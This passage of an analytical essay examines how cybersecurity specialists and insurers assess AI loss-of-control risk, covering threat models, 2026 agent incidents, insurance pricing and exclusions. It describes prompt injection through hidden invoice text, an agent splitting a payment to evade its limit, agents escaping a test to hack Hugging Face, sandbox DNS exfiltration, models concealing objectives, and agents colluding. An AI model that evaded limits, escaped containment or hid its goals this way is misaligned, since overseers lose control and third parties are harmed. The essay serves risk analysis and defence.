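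California's government reacted fairly quickly. On 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) called for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. The Government Operations Agency led the work and had to consult Cal OES. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, likewise concluded that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the definition matters beyond California.

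The recommendations came out on 18 November, the same day as the chatbot tests. They would expand incident reporting, require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would need new legislation. If legislators adopt them, California's officials would be able to act on the cause of an AI emergency as well as its consequences, at least while the developer can still switch the system off.

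## The cybersecurity specialist's view: look for the attacker and the flaw

Threat models in cybersecurity start with an attacker, so they work well for a criminal who misuses an AI system. They work less well for an AI system that gets around its owner's controls on its own. This may help explain why cybersecurity specialists seem to worry more about attackers than about loss of control.

### A threat model for one AI agent

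Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account. The agent reads suppliers' invoices and makes payments of up to £1,000 without asking anyone. A security specialist has to decide whether this is safe.

She starts with the assets, meaning what the company could lose. These are its money, the contracts and customers' addresses in the mailbox, and the agent's passwords, which a thief could copy. Next she lists the people who might want these things and works out how each would try to get them.

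| Attacker | Motive | Abilities | Weak point | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraudster | Money | Can email the company, like anyone else | The agent may obey instructions hidden in an invoice | Pay only bank accounts that an employee has approved |
| Dismissed bookkeeper | Money or revenge | Knows the suppliers and some passwords | Old passwords still work | Use passwords that expire within hours |
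| Rival wholesaler | The customer list | Can hire a skilled intruder | The agent can read every mailbox | Let the agent read only the invoices |

The cybersecurity specialist considers the fraudster first, because anybody can send an email. A fraudster might write in white text on a white page that a supplier's bank details have changed. An employee wouldn't see the text, but the AI agent might treat it as an instruction. Specialists call this prompt injection. To test her defence, the specialist sends the agent a fake invoice and checks whether it pays.

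The specialist lists the agent in this table only under weak points. Security people have long called a program in its position a "confused deputy", because it has real authority that an outsider tricks it into misusing. She has good reasons for putting it there. The agent has no use for money and no grudge against the company, so she would have no motive to list for it. Moving it to the first column would not change the most important defence either, because a list of approved accounts blocks a payment to a stranger whoever had the idea.

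But suppose the company tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One is for £3,600, which is over the limit, so the agent pays it in four instalments of £900. The supplier is genuine and nobody has lost anything, but the limit now does little to restrict payments. An old password does no harm until somebody finds it, but this agent looked for a way past a defence and found one, as an attacker would. The specialist can cap the total paid to each supplier, but only if she thinks of it in time.

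*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) gives other examples of agents that do what someone asked in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to reduce a company's costs might cancel an essential emergency service, and one told to clear a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all.

### Why specialists put attackers and known flaws first

The well-known cyberattacks before 2026 all had people behind them. Even when a program spread much further than its maker intended, as the Morris worm did in 1988, a person had written and released it. In 2025, Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, still thought AI was far from doing "its own thing without human interaction giving it a purpose" (Transformer, *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*).

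Security teams also have more real flaws to repair than time to repair them. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that attackers still rely mostly on tricking people and on bugs that are already public. Fixing a public bug in the mail server certainly makes the company safer and may also remove a way in for a runaway agent, while a week spent imagining that agent might achieve nothing.

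Security teams generally expect a researcher who reports a flaw to demonstrate it, because reports of imaginary flaws waste so much of their time. Until 2026, people who warned about AI loss of control could offer only limited demonstrations, mostly from artificial tests. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that others often dismissed such warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

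Tom Johansmeyer made a version of this complaint in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He noticed how often writers on AI and cybersecurity used words like "could" and "may", and took this as a sign that they had little experience to draw on. That is reasonable, but people have to use the same words about any first-time event, as a planner would about a dam failure if they had never seen one.

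Johansmeyer's better argument is historical. In 1993, two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming, and governments worried about it for decades. Johansmeyer thinks the evidence never justified that worry, and points to Russia's disappointing results with cyberattacks in Ukraine. Saxe similarly says that a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for four hours, until the operators switched to manual control. But he thinks that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel might finally make cyberwar matter, so he does not conclude from the old false alarm that the new one is also false.

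Alarm is also good for business. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it said an unreleased model involved had state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that this warning "conveniently serves as an ad". In Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, security company executives said the incident showed the need for better control of AI agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised defenders to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it.

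This habit is healthy, but a self-serving claim can still be true. Marketing explains some of OpenAI's wording but not the break-in, which Hugging Face had already reported, with a log of more than 17,000 events, before OpenAI identified the agent as its own. A company gains little by announcing that somebody has broken into its systems.

### Which of the 2025 arguments have lasted

John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer in 2025 that, judging by base rates, even very large cyberattacks are expensive but do not change the world. The costliest in history was probably NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Halstead also thought that attacks on the best-defended infrastructure required varied, unsupervised work in unfamiliar systems, and that an AI able to do this would be close to artificial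 general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

The argument about cost has held up better than the argument about ability. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, so the disclosed damage was much smaller than NotPetya's. But the models had carried out a long, unsupervised operation in somebody else's network. Jánošík's remark holds only if read narrowly, because people gave the models the purpose of solving a test but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

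Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, had objected to this sort of reassurance in the same article. With no past data on such systems, she said, people might feel safer than they are, and could not wait for a failure and correct it afterwards. That is a serious problem for a profession that wants demonstrations. A specialist can reasonably ask to see an escape from a sealed test network, but it would be foolish to insist on seeing an irreversible one.

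### Milton Mueller's objection to the whole idea

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the most alarming scenarios rest on conceptual mistakes. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. The Internet Governance Project, the research group he directs, summarized an earlier white paper version in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024). The summary lists linked fallacies behind the extinction scenarios, including the belief that a machine can have a general intelligence like a person's, and anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they were human.

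The charge of anthropomorphism explains why the motive is blank in the wholesaler's threat model. If software has no desires, nobody can fill in a motive for it, and it is odd to call it an attacker. Mueller is right that people easily start talking about AI as if it were plotting. But the agent that split the invoice into four needed no desires of its own, because it had an instruction to follow and an obstacle in the way. The argument from instrumental convergence also holds when a person set the goal.

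His doubt about general intelligence matters less for security than it may for philosophy. An AI system that was very good at breaking into computers could escape its owner's control even if it was very bad at running a business.

Mueller also told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He may be right, but the same would apply to computer scientists who offer reassurance. According to the university, he had studied information technology policy for four decades and had never seen a technology described as a harbinger of doom until AI. Johansmeyer discounts the alarm for almost the opposite reason, that he has already seen the same kind of alarm about cyberwar. If Mueller is right that this alarm is new, earlier false alarms are a weaker guide to it.

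### What Bruce Schneier has said since 2018

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard and one of the profession's best-known writers, is hard to place on either side. In a 2018 book he wrote that he was less worried about AI than about other technologies, and that fear of AI reflected society more than it predicted the future. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

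That same week, on 1 June, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, even though he had signed the statement. When he signed, he had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought fair, and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He considered AI a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

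Schneier also expected people to see any new security risks coming "long before they get here". He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had joked that the world would get annoying machines first, then grumpy ones, and only later truly dangerous ones.

He was still fairly relaxed in 2025, when he told Transformer that he was not worried. He said early attempts to have an AI break into a network had gone poorly, and that defenders would gain most in the long run because they can repair the flaws they find. But he expected attacks to improve before then, and called that period "kind of scary". The same year he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. He called it a sober book about very real risks that sceptics and believers both needed to understand, without agreeing with its title.

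By the summer of 2026 he was writing constantly about what he calls genie behaviour, in which an AI system fulfils a request in a way the person never wanted. In an August speech to the DEF CON hacking conference, which he adapted as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he distinguished people who hack AI systems, people who hack with AI, and AI systems that hack on their own without malice. He called the last "potentially the most destabilizing".

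His reason was that people might not notice. Volkswagen's engineers once programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and for years nobody caught them. Schneier thinks an AI system told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the test could come up with the same cheat, and its programmers would be pleased with the result. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation in 2023 of ample warning. The attempts at network break-ins that he called poor in 2025 came only about a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, so that warning was short too. But the intrusion did little damage and alerted everyone to the danger, much as he had predicted.

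At the end of September, Schneier (2026) said in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* that he was much more worried about human hackers with AI than about AI acting autonomously. The two views are compatible if criminals are the greater danger now and autonomous hacking could become the greater one. He also objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI company. He complained that newspapers had described OpenAI's agents as hacking an Australian government agency when the file the agents took was public. He is right that little harm resulted. But the agents had probed the site for flaws and bypassed its controls, and an employer would want an explanation if a contractor did that.

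Another reason Schneier gives loss of control less weight in policy is that he thinks prevention is hopeless. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he dismisses export controls, research pauses and compulsory kill switches as futile, because capable models are now free to download and national laws don't apply abroad. He would put the effort into defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on it, safety restrictions on the leading American models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model.

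The argument is strong for criminals, who can choose a model with no restrictions, but weaker for an accident inside a laboratory. The two models that attacked Hugging Face, one of them unreleased, were running in OpenAI's own test, where the developer's ability to stop them mattered a great deal. California's proposed shutdown power might be useful in a case like that, though it would do nothing about a model on a criminal's computer.

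### How specialists reacted in July 2026

Much of the public argument after OpenAI's disclosure was about whether its agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he said, and it did so by cheating. Gkoutzis called the general concern somewhat misplaced, since researchers had documented this sort of cheating for years. Daniel Card of BCS, the British professional body for computing, thought there was too little technical detail for firm conclusions, and warned against "apocalyptic" headlines.

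Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagreed that the agent had simply done as it was told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Saxe, who has a security background, said that people would look back on the incident as a turning point and that loss of this kind was "no longer an academic topic".

These specialists differ less on the facts than these remarks suggest. Woodward thought it slightly reckless to let the agent get so far, and Gkoutzis said the real story was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test. His point about years of documentation could also support more concern, because a familiar fault deserves more attention once it starts to reach other companies' databases. But journalists and a press office chose whom to quote, so we can't tell from these reactions how many specialists hold each view.

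Oliver Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, took a position most of them could probably accept. He said that the agent had not gone rogue in the science-fiction sense, but that people should rely much more on containment than on a model's obedience.

### Assume failure, and plan for insiders

Buckley's advice comes from a tradition within security that puts less weight on who the attacker is. Its practitioners assume that some defence will fail and try to limit the damage. A "zero trust" network checks every user and program, including those already inside. "Defence in depth" places further barriers behind the first, so that one mistake is not enough to let an intruder through.

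Several specialists told WIRED that OpenAI had neglected these basics. Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of the cloud security company Edera, treats all AI, and anything it touches, as "fully untrusted". Edera sells products for this purpose, so Zenla has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice follows from principles that the profession adopted long before AI agents existed.

The same tradition makes specialists suspicious of safeguards that nobody has tried to break. For example, ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. SANS Internet Storm Center describes how researchers at Check Point, a security company, hid data in those lookups and also sent commands back in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. A specialist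 who has seen such a block fail will want to test an AI kill switch before trusting it.

Safeguards can also go out of date while an agent is working. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of its test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). An agent may gain new tools and access during a long task, and Alabi thinks each gain should prompt a new decision about whether to let it continue.

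Companies already face a version of this problem with their own staff. A bank clerk has a password and a good reason to be in the building, so a stronger front door doesn't protect the bank from her. Banks require two people to open the vault, make staff take holidays so that somebody else sees their accounts, and cancel their access on the day they leave. These rules help against greed, blackmail and honest mistakes, and banks apply them without trying to work out which clerk will turn dishonest.

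The wholesaler's specialist could treat the agent in the same way. She could list it separately in the first column and write "unknown" under motive, so she would not have to decide whether AI systems have goals. Then she would stop it from editing its own records, have an employee approve new suppliers, and set an alarm for unusual runs of payments, such as four of £900 to the same firm.

The comparison with insiders has limits. Prison doesn't deter an agent as it does a clerk. Two agents built on one model might make the same mistake at the same moment, which two clerks seldom do, so a second agent's approval is worth less than a second person's. Agents may also cooperate. One of Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.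 But the company can record everything an agent does and test it on a thousand fake invoices first, though the test helps only if the agent behaves the same way with real ones.

Specialists who think this way can take loss of control seriously without expecting a malicious machine. They ask what happens after the controls fail, and if the agent is capable enough, it may be impossible to regain control of it. Some took the risk seriously before the July demonstration. Ritika Verma, a cybersecurity professional, co-wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report on warning signs published that February, with two others. Saxe thinks basic, well-known precautions would have stopped the escapes of 2026, but he does not expect them to be enough a year later.

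## The insurer's view: a risk without loss data or limits cannot be priced

An insurer can refuse to cover AI loss of control and still think it quite likely. To sell insurance, it needs an estimate of the average loss and enough money to pay all the claims in a bad year. With AI, insurers have few past claims to base the estimate on, and a single failure could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

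### How insurers build a premium

A premium has three main parts: the expected loss, a charge for uncertainty and the insurer's expenses. Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer might add a few hundred dollars because some years are worse than average and the 1% might be wrong, and $3,000 for surveyors, brokers and office staff.

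Fire insurers can check the 1% against decades of claims. Without such a record for an AI agent that pays invoices, one underwriter (the person who decides which risks to accept and at what price) might put the yearly chance of a $1 million loss at 0.1%, and another might put it at 5%. Those estimates imply expected losses of $1,000 and $50,000 a year. If the insurer charges $50,000 to be safe, careful companies will go without cover and reckless ones will buy it, which economists call adverse selection. If it charges $1,000 and the 5% estimate is right, it will lose an average of $49,000 a year on each policy.

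Many businesses want insurance against AI risks. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. The survey was for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. They worried most about cyberattacks, followed by liability to other people and disruption to their own business.

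### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI and concluded that it fails three.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Difficulty with generative AI | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Errors may be systematic, and few companies check for them properly | No |
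| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it | Faulty code could disrupt services across an economy | Yes |
| Average loss | Moderate | Fines and damage to reputation can be large | Yes |
| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far, though more should come | No |
| Information | The insurer can check what customers tell it | Insurers struggle to verify how a business uses AI | Yes |
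| Premium | Covers the costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up | No |
| Coverage limit | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover fits public values | Some AI output is harmful or biased | No |
| Legality | The law permits cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

Jia and colleagues call such scoring inherently subjective, and the judgment on average loss is the most debatable. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends that judgment with four cases. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, a fake video of executives cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.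 The amounts vary enormously, but they come from a wrong answer, a fraud, a libel claim and a copyright dispute, which insurers would normally price separately rather than average together.

The scores apply to ordinary business use. The report sorts AI risks, including faulty output, cyberattacks, biased decisions and energy use, into seven groups, but none covers a system that escapes its owner's control. An appendix reprints an older list by Eling that includes "rogue AI and oversight failure", so at least one of the three researchers already knew of the idea. They probably left it out because companies don't ask for insurance against it.

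Loss of control would almost certainly score worse. No insurer could survive the maximum loss in the most severe scenarios, and there are hardly any claims to estimate frequency from. The information problem is also worse. Adverse selection assumes that the customer knows more than the insurer, but an AI developer may not know how its own model will behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether models are aligned "may decline as a result". An insurer can inspect a warehouse, but to assess loss of control it would be relying on tests that the developer itself doubts.

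### When every policy pays at once

Insurers can cope with many losses as long as the losses don't affect all their customers at once. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many claims that arise from one cause at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The losses might be independent, like fires in different towns, or they might all come from one cause, such as a fault in an AI model that all 10,000 customers use.

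| | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | about $10 million | about $1 billion |
| Typical year | $70 million to $130 million in claims | no claims |
| Worst year in 200 | about $127 million in claims | $10 billion in claims |
| Extra capital needed for that year | about $27 million | $9.9 billion |
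| Yearly cost of that capital, per policy | about $200 | about $79,000 |

The standard deviation measures how far a year's total typically differs from the average. For one policy it is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. If losses are independent, good luck at some companies largely offsets bad luck at others, so the standard deviation for 10,000 policies is only √10,000, or 100, times as large. If a shared cause means that either every company has a loss or none does, it is 10,000 times as large.

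The last row assumes that investors want 8% a year for leaving their money at risk. Each customer in the right-hand column would then have to pay nearly $90,000 a year, before expenses, for a 1% chance of receiving $1 million. No sensible company would pay that much, but no sensible insurer would charge much less. The chance of a loss is 1% in both columns, so an insurer can turn down the right-hand group and insure the other while considering a loss equally likely for both.

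Real risks are seldom entirely shared or entirely independent. But if only a tenth of each policy's risk came from the shared fault and the rest were independent, the standard deviation would still be over $300 million, about thirty times what it would be if all the risk were independent.

According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the same fear to the Financial Times, saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that ends up as "1,000 or 10,000 losses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line passes thousands of identical defective products before anybody notices.

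Insurers cover hurricanes, even though these also produce many claims at once. They pass part of the loss to reinsurers, which insure insurers. A reinsurer can balance storms in Florida against earthquakes in Japan because the two rarely come in the same year. This works much less well for AI, since companies in both places may use the same model. Loss of control could be even worse if an escaped system copied itself from one customer to the next.

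### Disasters that an insurer can leave out

A slightly rarer catastrophe can drop out of the capital calculation. Solvency II, the European Union's main rule for insurers, requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so it disregards the most extreme 0.5% of outcomes. If the shared fault had a yearly chance of 0.4% instead of 1%, then considered alone it would add nothing to the required capital, although the expected loss would still be $40 million a year.

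Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.996^25, or about 9.5%. Few homeowners would ignore a 9.5% chance of losing their house before paying off the mortgage.

An insurer with other business would have to hold slightly more. If it also had the 10,000 independent policies, the rule would require roughly another $5 million, whether the catastrophe cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Regulators know about this weakness and also require insurers to run stress tests. Switzerland's capital rule accounts for the event because it uses the average loss across the worst 1% of years, which is about $4 billion here. But an actuary who works only to the 1-in-200 standard could apply it correctly and still have no reason to study a disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening.

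Short contracts also give insurers less reason to look ahead. An underwriter who expects loss of control to become a serious danger in 2031 doesn't have to charge for it in a one-year policy that starts in 2027. She can exclude it from the policies she writes in 2030, provided the warning signs come before the disaster.

Most commercial policies have limits too. A policy with a $1 million limit pays $1 million whether the damage comes to $2 million or $2 trillion, so the underwriter doesn't need to know which is more likely. The insurer's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Either a $10 billion or a $1 trillion event would bankrupt an insurer with $5 billion in capital and leave policyholders and taxpayers to bear the rest, while human extinction would produce no claims.

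### The exclusions

For years insurers covered AI without intending to, because their standard policies did not mention it. Lyons says coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". CSIS cites a July 2026 industry report that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover, helped write that report, so they had a commercial reason to point out the gap. An insurer that covers loss of control silently has made no judgement about how likely it is.

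Insurers began seeking to exclude AI-related claims in late 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that the American insurer W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under this wording a company could lose its cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons explains that one of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, as well as for libel and similar claims. More than 60 insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS.

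These figures can overstate the retreat. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. CSIS also relies on a table that Jia and colleagues adapted from Aon. It compares 14 AI dangers with eight kinds of policy, and in 83 of the 112 combinations the policy excludes the danger unless the customer buys a special addition. But some of those exclusions have little to do with AI. For example, a policy for employment disputes would not cover a product recall even if AI were not involved.

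### Who counts as an attacker?

Cyber insurance raises a different problem, because policies are often worded with a human attacker in mind. Rooprai and Saini (2026) spoke to eight executives, as well as analysts, for an August Reuters report, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. They reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after AI agents had escaped from developers' tests and attacked other companies. The insurers wanted to settle whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under the usual definition, and who is liable for what it does.

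Suppose the furniture wholesaler from the previous section has a policy that pays when "an unauthorised person" enters its systems. It could lose its customer list in three ways, with the same loss each time. If a criminal steals the agent's password and deletes the list, the policy pays. If the agent deletes the list by itself while trying to save storage space, the insurer could reply that the agent had permission to be there and isn't a person. If another company's escaped agent breaks in and deletes the list, the access is unauthorised, but a lawyer could still argue over whether an agent is a "person".

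CSIS describes a similar worry among insurance customers. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a review with contributions from about 700 heads of corporate security advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer might not pay for damage caused by the company's own AI agent.

Insurers responded quickly and practically to the summer's incidents. Their review of a definition shows that they think such claims are possible, at least on a small scale. It isn't evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is, because they would need to fix the wording even if they expected no claim larger than one for a deleted customer list. The industry was already moving in this direction. CSIS reports that the Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days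 before OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic warned, Nolan reports, that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said insurers might lack the expertise.

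The prospectus treats loss of control as one possible cause. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage about AI systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", for example because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour.

The filing is weak evidence of likelihood. Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot sue them later for failing to disclose one. This filing also comes from an AI developer rather than an insurer, and it gives no probability.

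The claim about capacity is easier to check and looks right. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The least costly loss-of-control scenario in Apollo Research's review came to about $30 billion, a hundred times as much. Insurance can fall short even for an ordinary lawsuit. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement.

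### Why a refusal is not a forecast

Home insurance usually excludes war. Insurers know that wars happen, but a war could destroy thousands of insured homes in a week, more than they could pay for. An insurer that refuses to cover AI catastrophes may do so for the same reason.

An insurer that was certain loss of control could never happen should be glad to cover it, because it would collect premiums and never pay a claim. So a refusal is evidence that insurers consider it possible, but only slight evidence, because the people who write AI exclusions seem to be thinking mainly about lawsuits. CSIS cites figures showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. An exclusion meant for copyright and libel claims also excludes loss of control, even if nobody at the insurer has thought about it.

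The sale of AI cover is also a poor guide to how much damage AI could do. According to CSIS, Armilla AI sells policies of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. An insurer that sells a policy with a $50 million limit can lose no more than $50 million on it, even if the insured company's AI does a trillion dollars of damage.

An insurer may exclude AI risks, or charge nothing for loss of control, without having estimated how likely it is. Outsiders can easily misread either decision. A campaigner may cite the exclusions as proof that insurers fear an AI catastrophe, while a company director who sees no charge for loss of control in the premium may assume that the experts put the risk close to zero.

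Refusing to cover a risk can still lead insurers to discount it later. Once an insurer has excluded loss of control, it has no financial reason to study it, and its actuaries will spend their time on risks that could cost the company money. Exclusions made because the risk couldn't be priced could then leave the profession with nobody who has thought about how likely it is.

### The case that insurers can cope

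Some insurance specialists think the industry will cope with AI, as it has with other new technologies. In *Insights*, an article for the Society of Actuaries' magazine, Eling, Jia and Wang expect AI insurance to mature as cyber insurance did, with insurers learning from experience. According to CSIS, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more confident. They argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

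Eling and colleagues expect insurers' methods to improve, though they also say that losses from generative AI are hard to predict and that data are scarce. They are probably right about everyday failures. Munich Re, for example, agrees on an acceptable error rate with a customer and pays if the AI system does worse. This works because both sides can measure how often a system misreads a mortgage application. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, even with a steady supply of moderate breaches for insurers to learn from, and loss of control might not produce a similar supply of moderate losses.

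The best argument against waiting for data comes from nuclear power. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that every new risk starts without a loss record. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The latest US government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, even though they had very little data. Trout did this research before joining AIUC.

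Trout thinks AI risk should in some ways be easier to assess than nuclear risk, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and cannot do that to a reactor. This is true of most AI failures, but loss of control may be an exception, since a system that was deceiving its developers might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Such deception is the most important case for pricing loss of control, but Trout allows for it in passing, saying that AI insurers will face fewer adversaries than cyber insurers "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators".

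The nuclear record shows that an insurer can make a useful estimate without a long claims history, but not that private insurers can pay for the worst case. In the United States, they covered nuclear power only after Congress capped the liability and committed the government to cover part of it.

### Public backstops and government-run scenarios

CSIS recommends a similar arrangement for AI, a backstop in which the government pays for the part of a disaster that private companies cannot. In the version CSIS takes from the July industry report, private insurance would pay for roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by the whole AI industry would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that.

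With a $20 billion pool, taxpayers would owe $9.5 billion after a $30 billion disaster and nearly the full amount after a $1 trillion disaster. The backstop would keep insurers solvent and help victims, but for the largest events it would mostly shift the cost to the public.

It also has to be clear when the government must pay. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a $1.4 billion loss counted as an act of war. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses, some of which might have failed anyway. After a loss of control, just establishing that an AI system was responsible might take months.

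A developer that expects the government to pay for a disaster has less reason to spend money on preventing one, even in years when nothing happens. Making the industry pay first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. CSIS overlooks the problem when it argues that, if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and would therefore cost nothing.

Trout would prefer AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The main benefit would be inspections, because companies that had to pay for each other's accidents would have good reason to check each other's safeguards. A handful of developers is far too small a group to spread the cost of a catastrophe, and Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such risks.

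Better records would help insurers price less extreme events. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one for American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of incidents a year to that database, many of them near misses. For loss of control, near misses are probably the only data insurers can hope to get in time, and California's law does not require developers to report most of them.

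Each year, insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack as part of a US Treasury programme that shares the cost of terrorism with them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose extending this exercise to AI disasters that have not happened yet. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest relevant insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

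This would be cheap, and it would make insurers think about loss of control whether or not they cover it. An insurer might find that a single AI failure would trigger 40,000 of its policies, and lower its limits before anything went wrong. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That is useful if those catastrophes really are implausible, but if they are only unfamiliar, insurers could leave out the extremes, as British planners do when they settle on a reasonable worst case.

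Insurers in the exercise also estimate only how much an event would cost, so calculating an expected loss would require a separate estimate of its likelihood. The cost estimate itself depends on what the Treasury tells insurers to assume, such as the cloud provider restoring its service within 168 hours in the 2026 scenario. A loss-of-control scenario would need a similar assumption about when people regained control, and insurers would have no claims record to check it against.

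## The opposing view: professional experience does not carry over to AI

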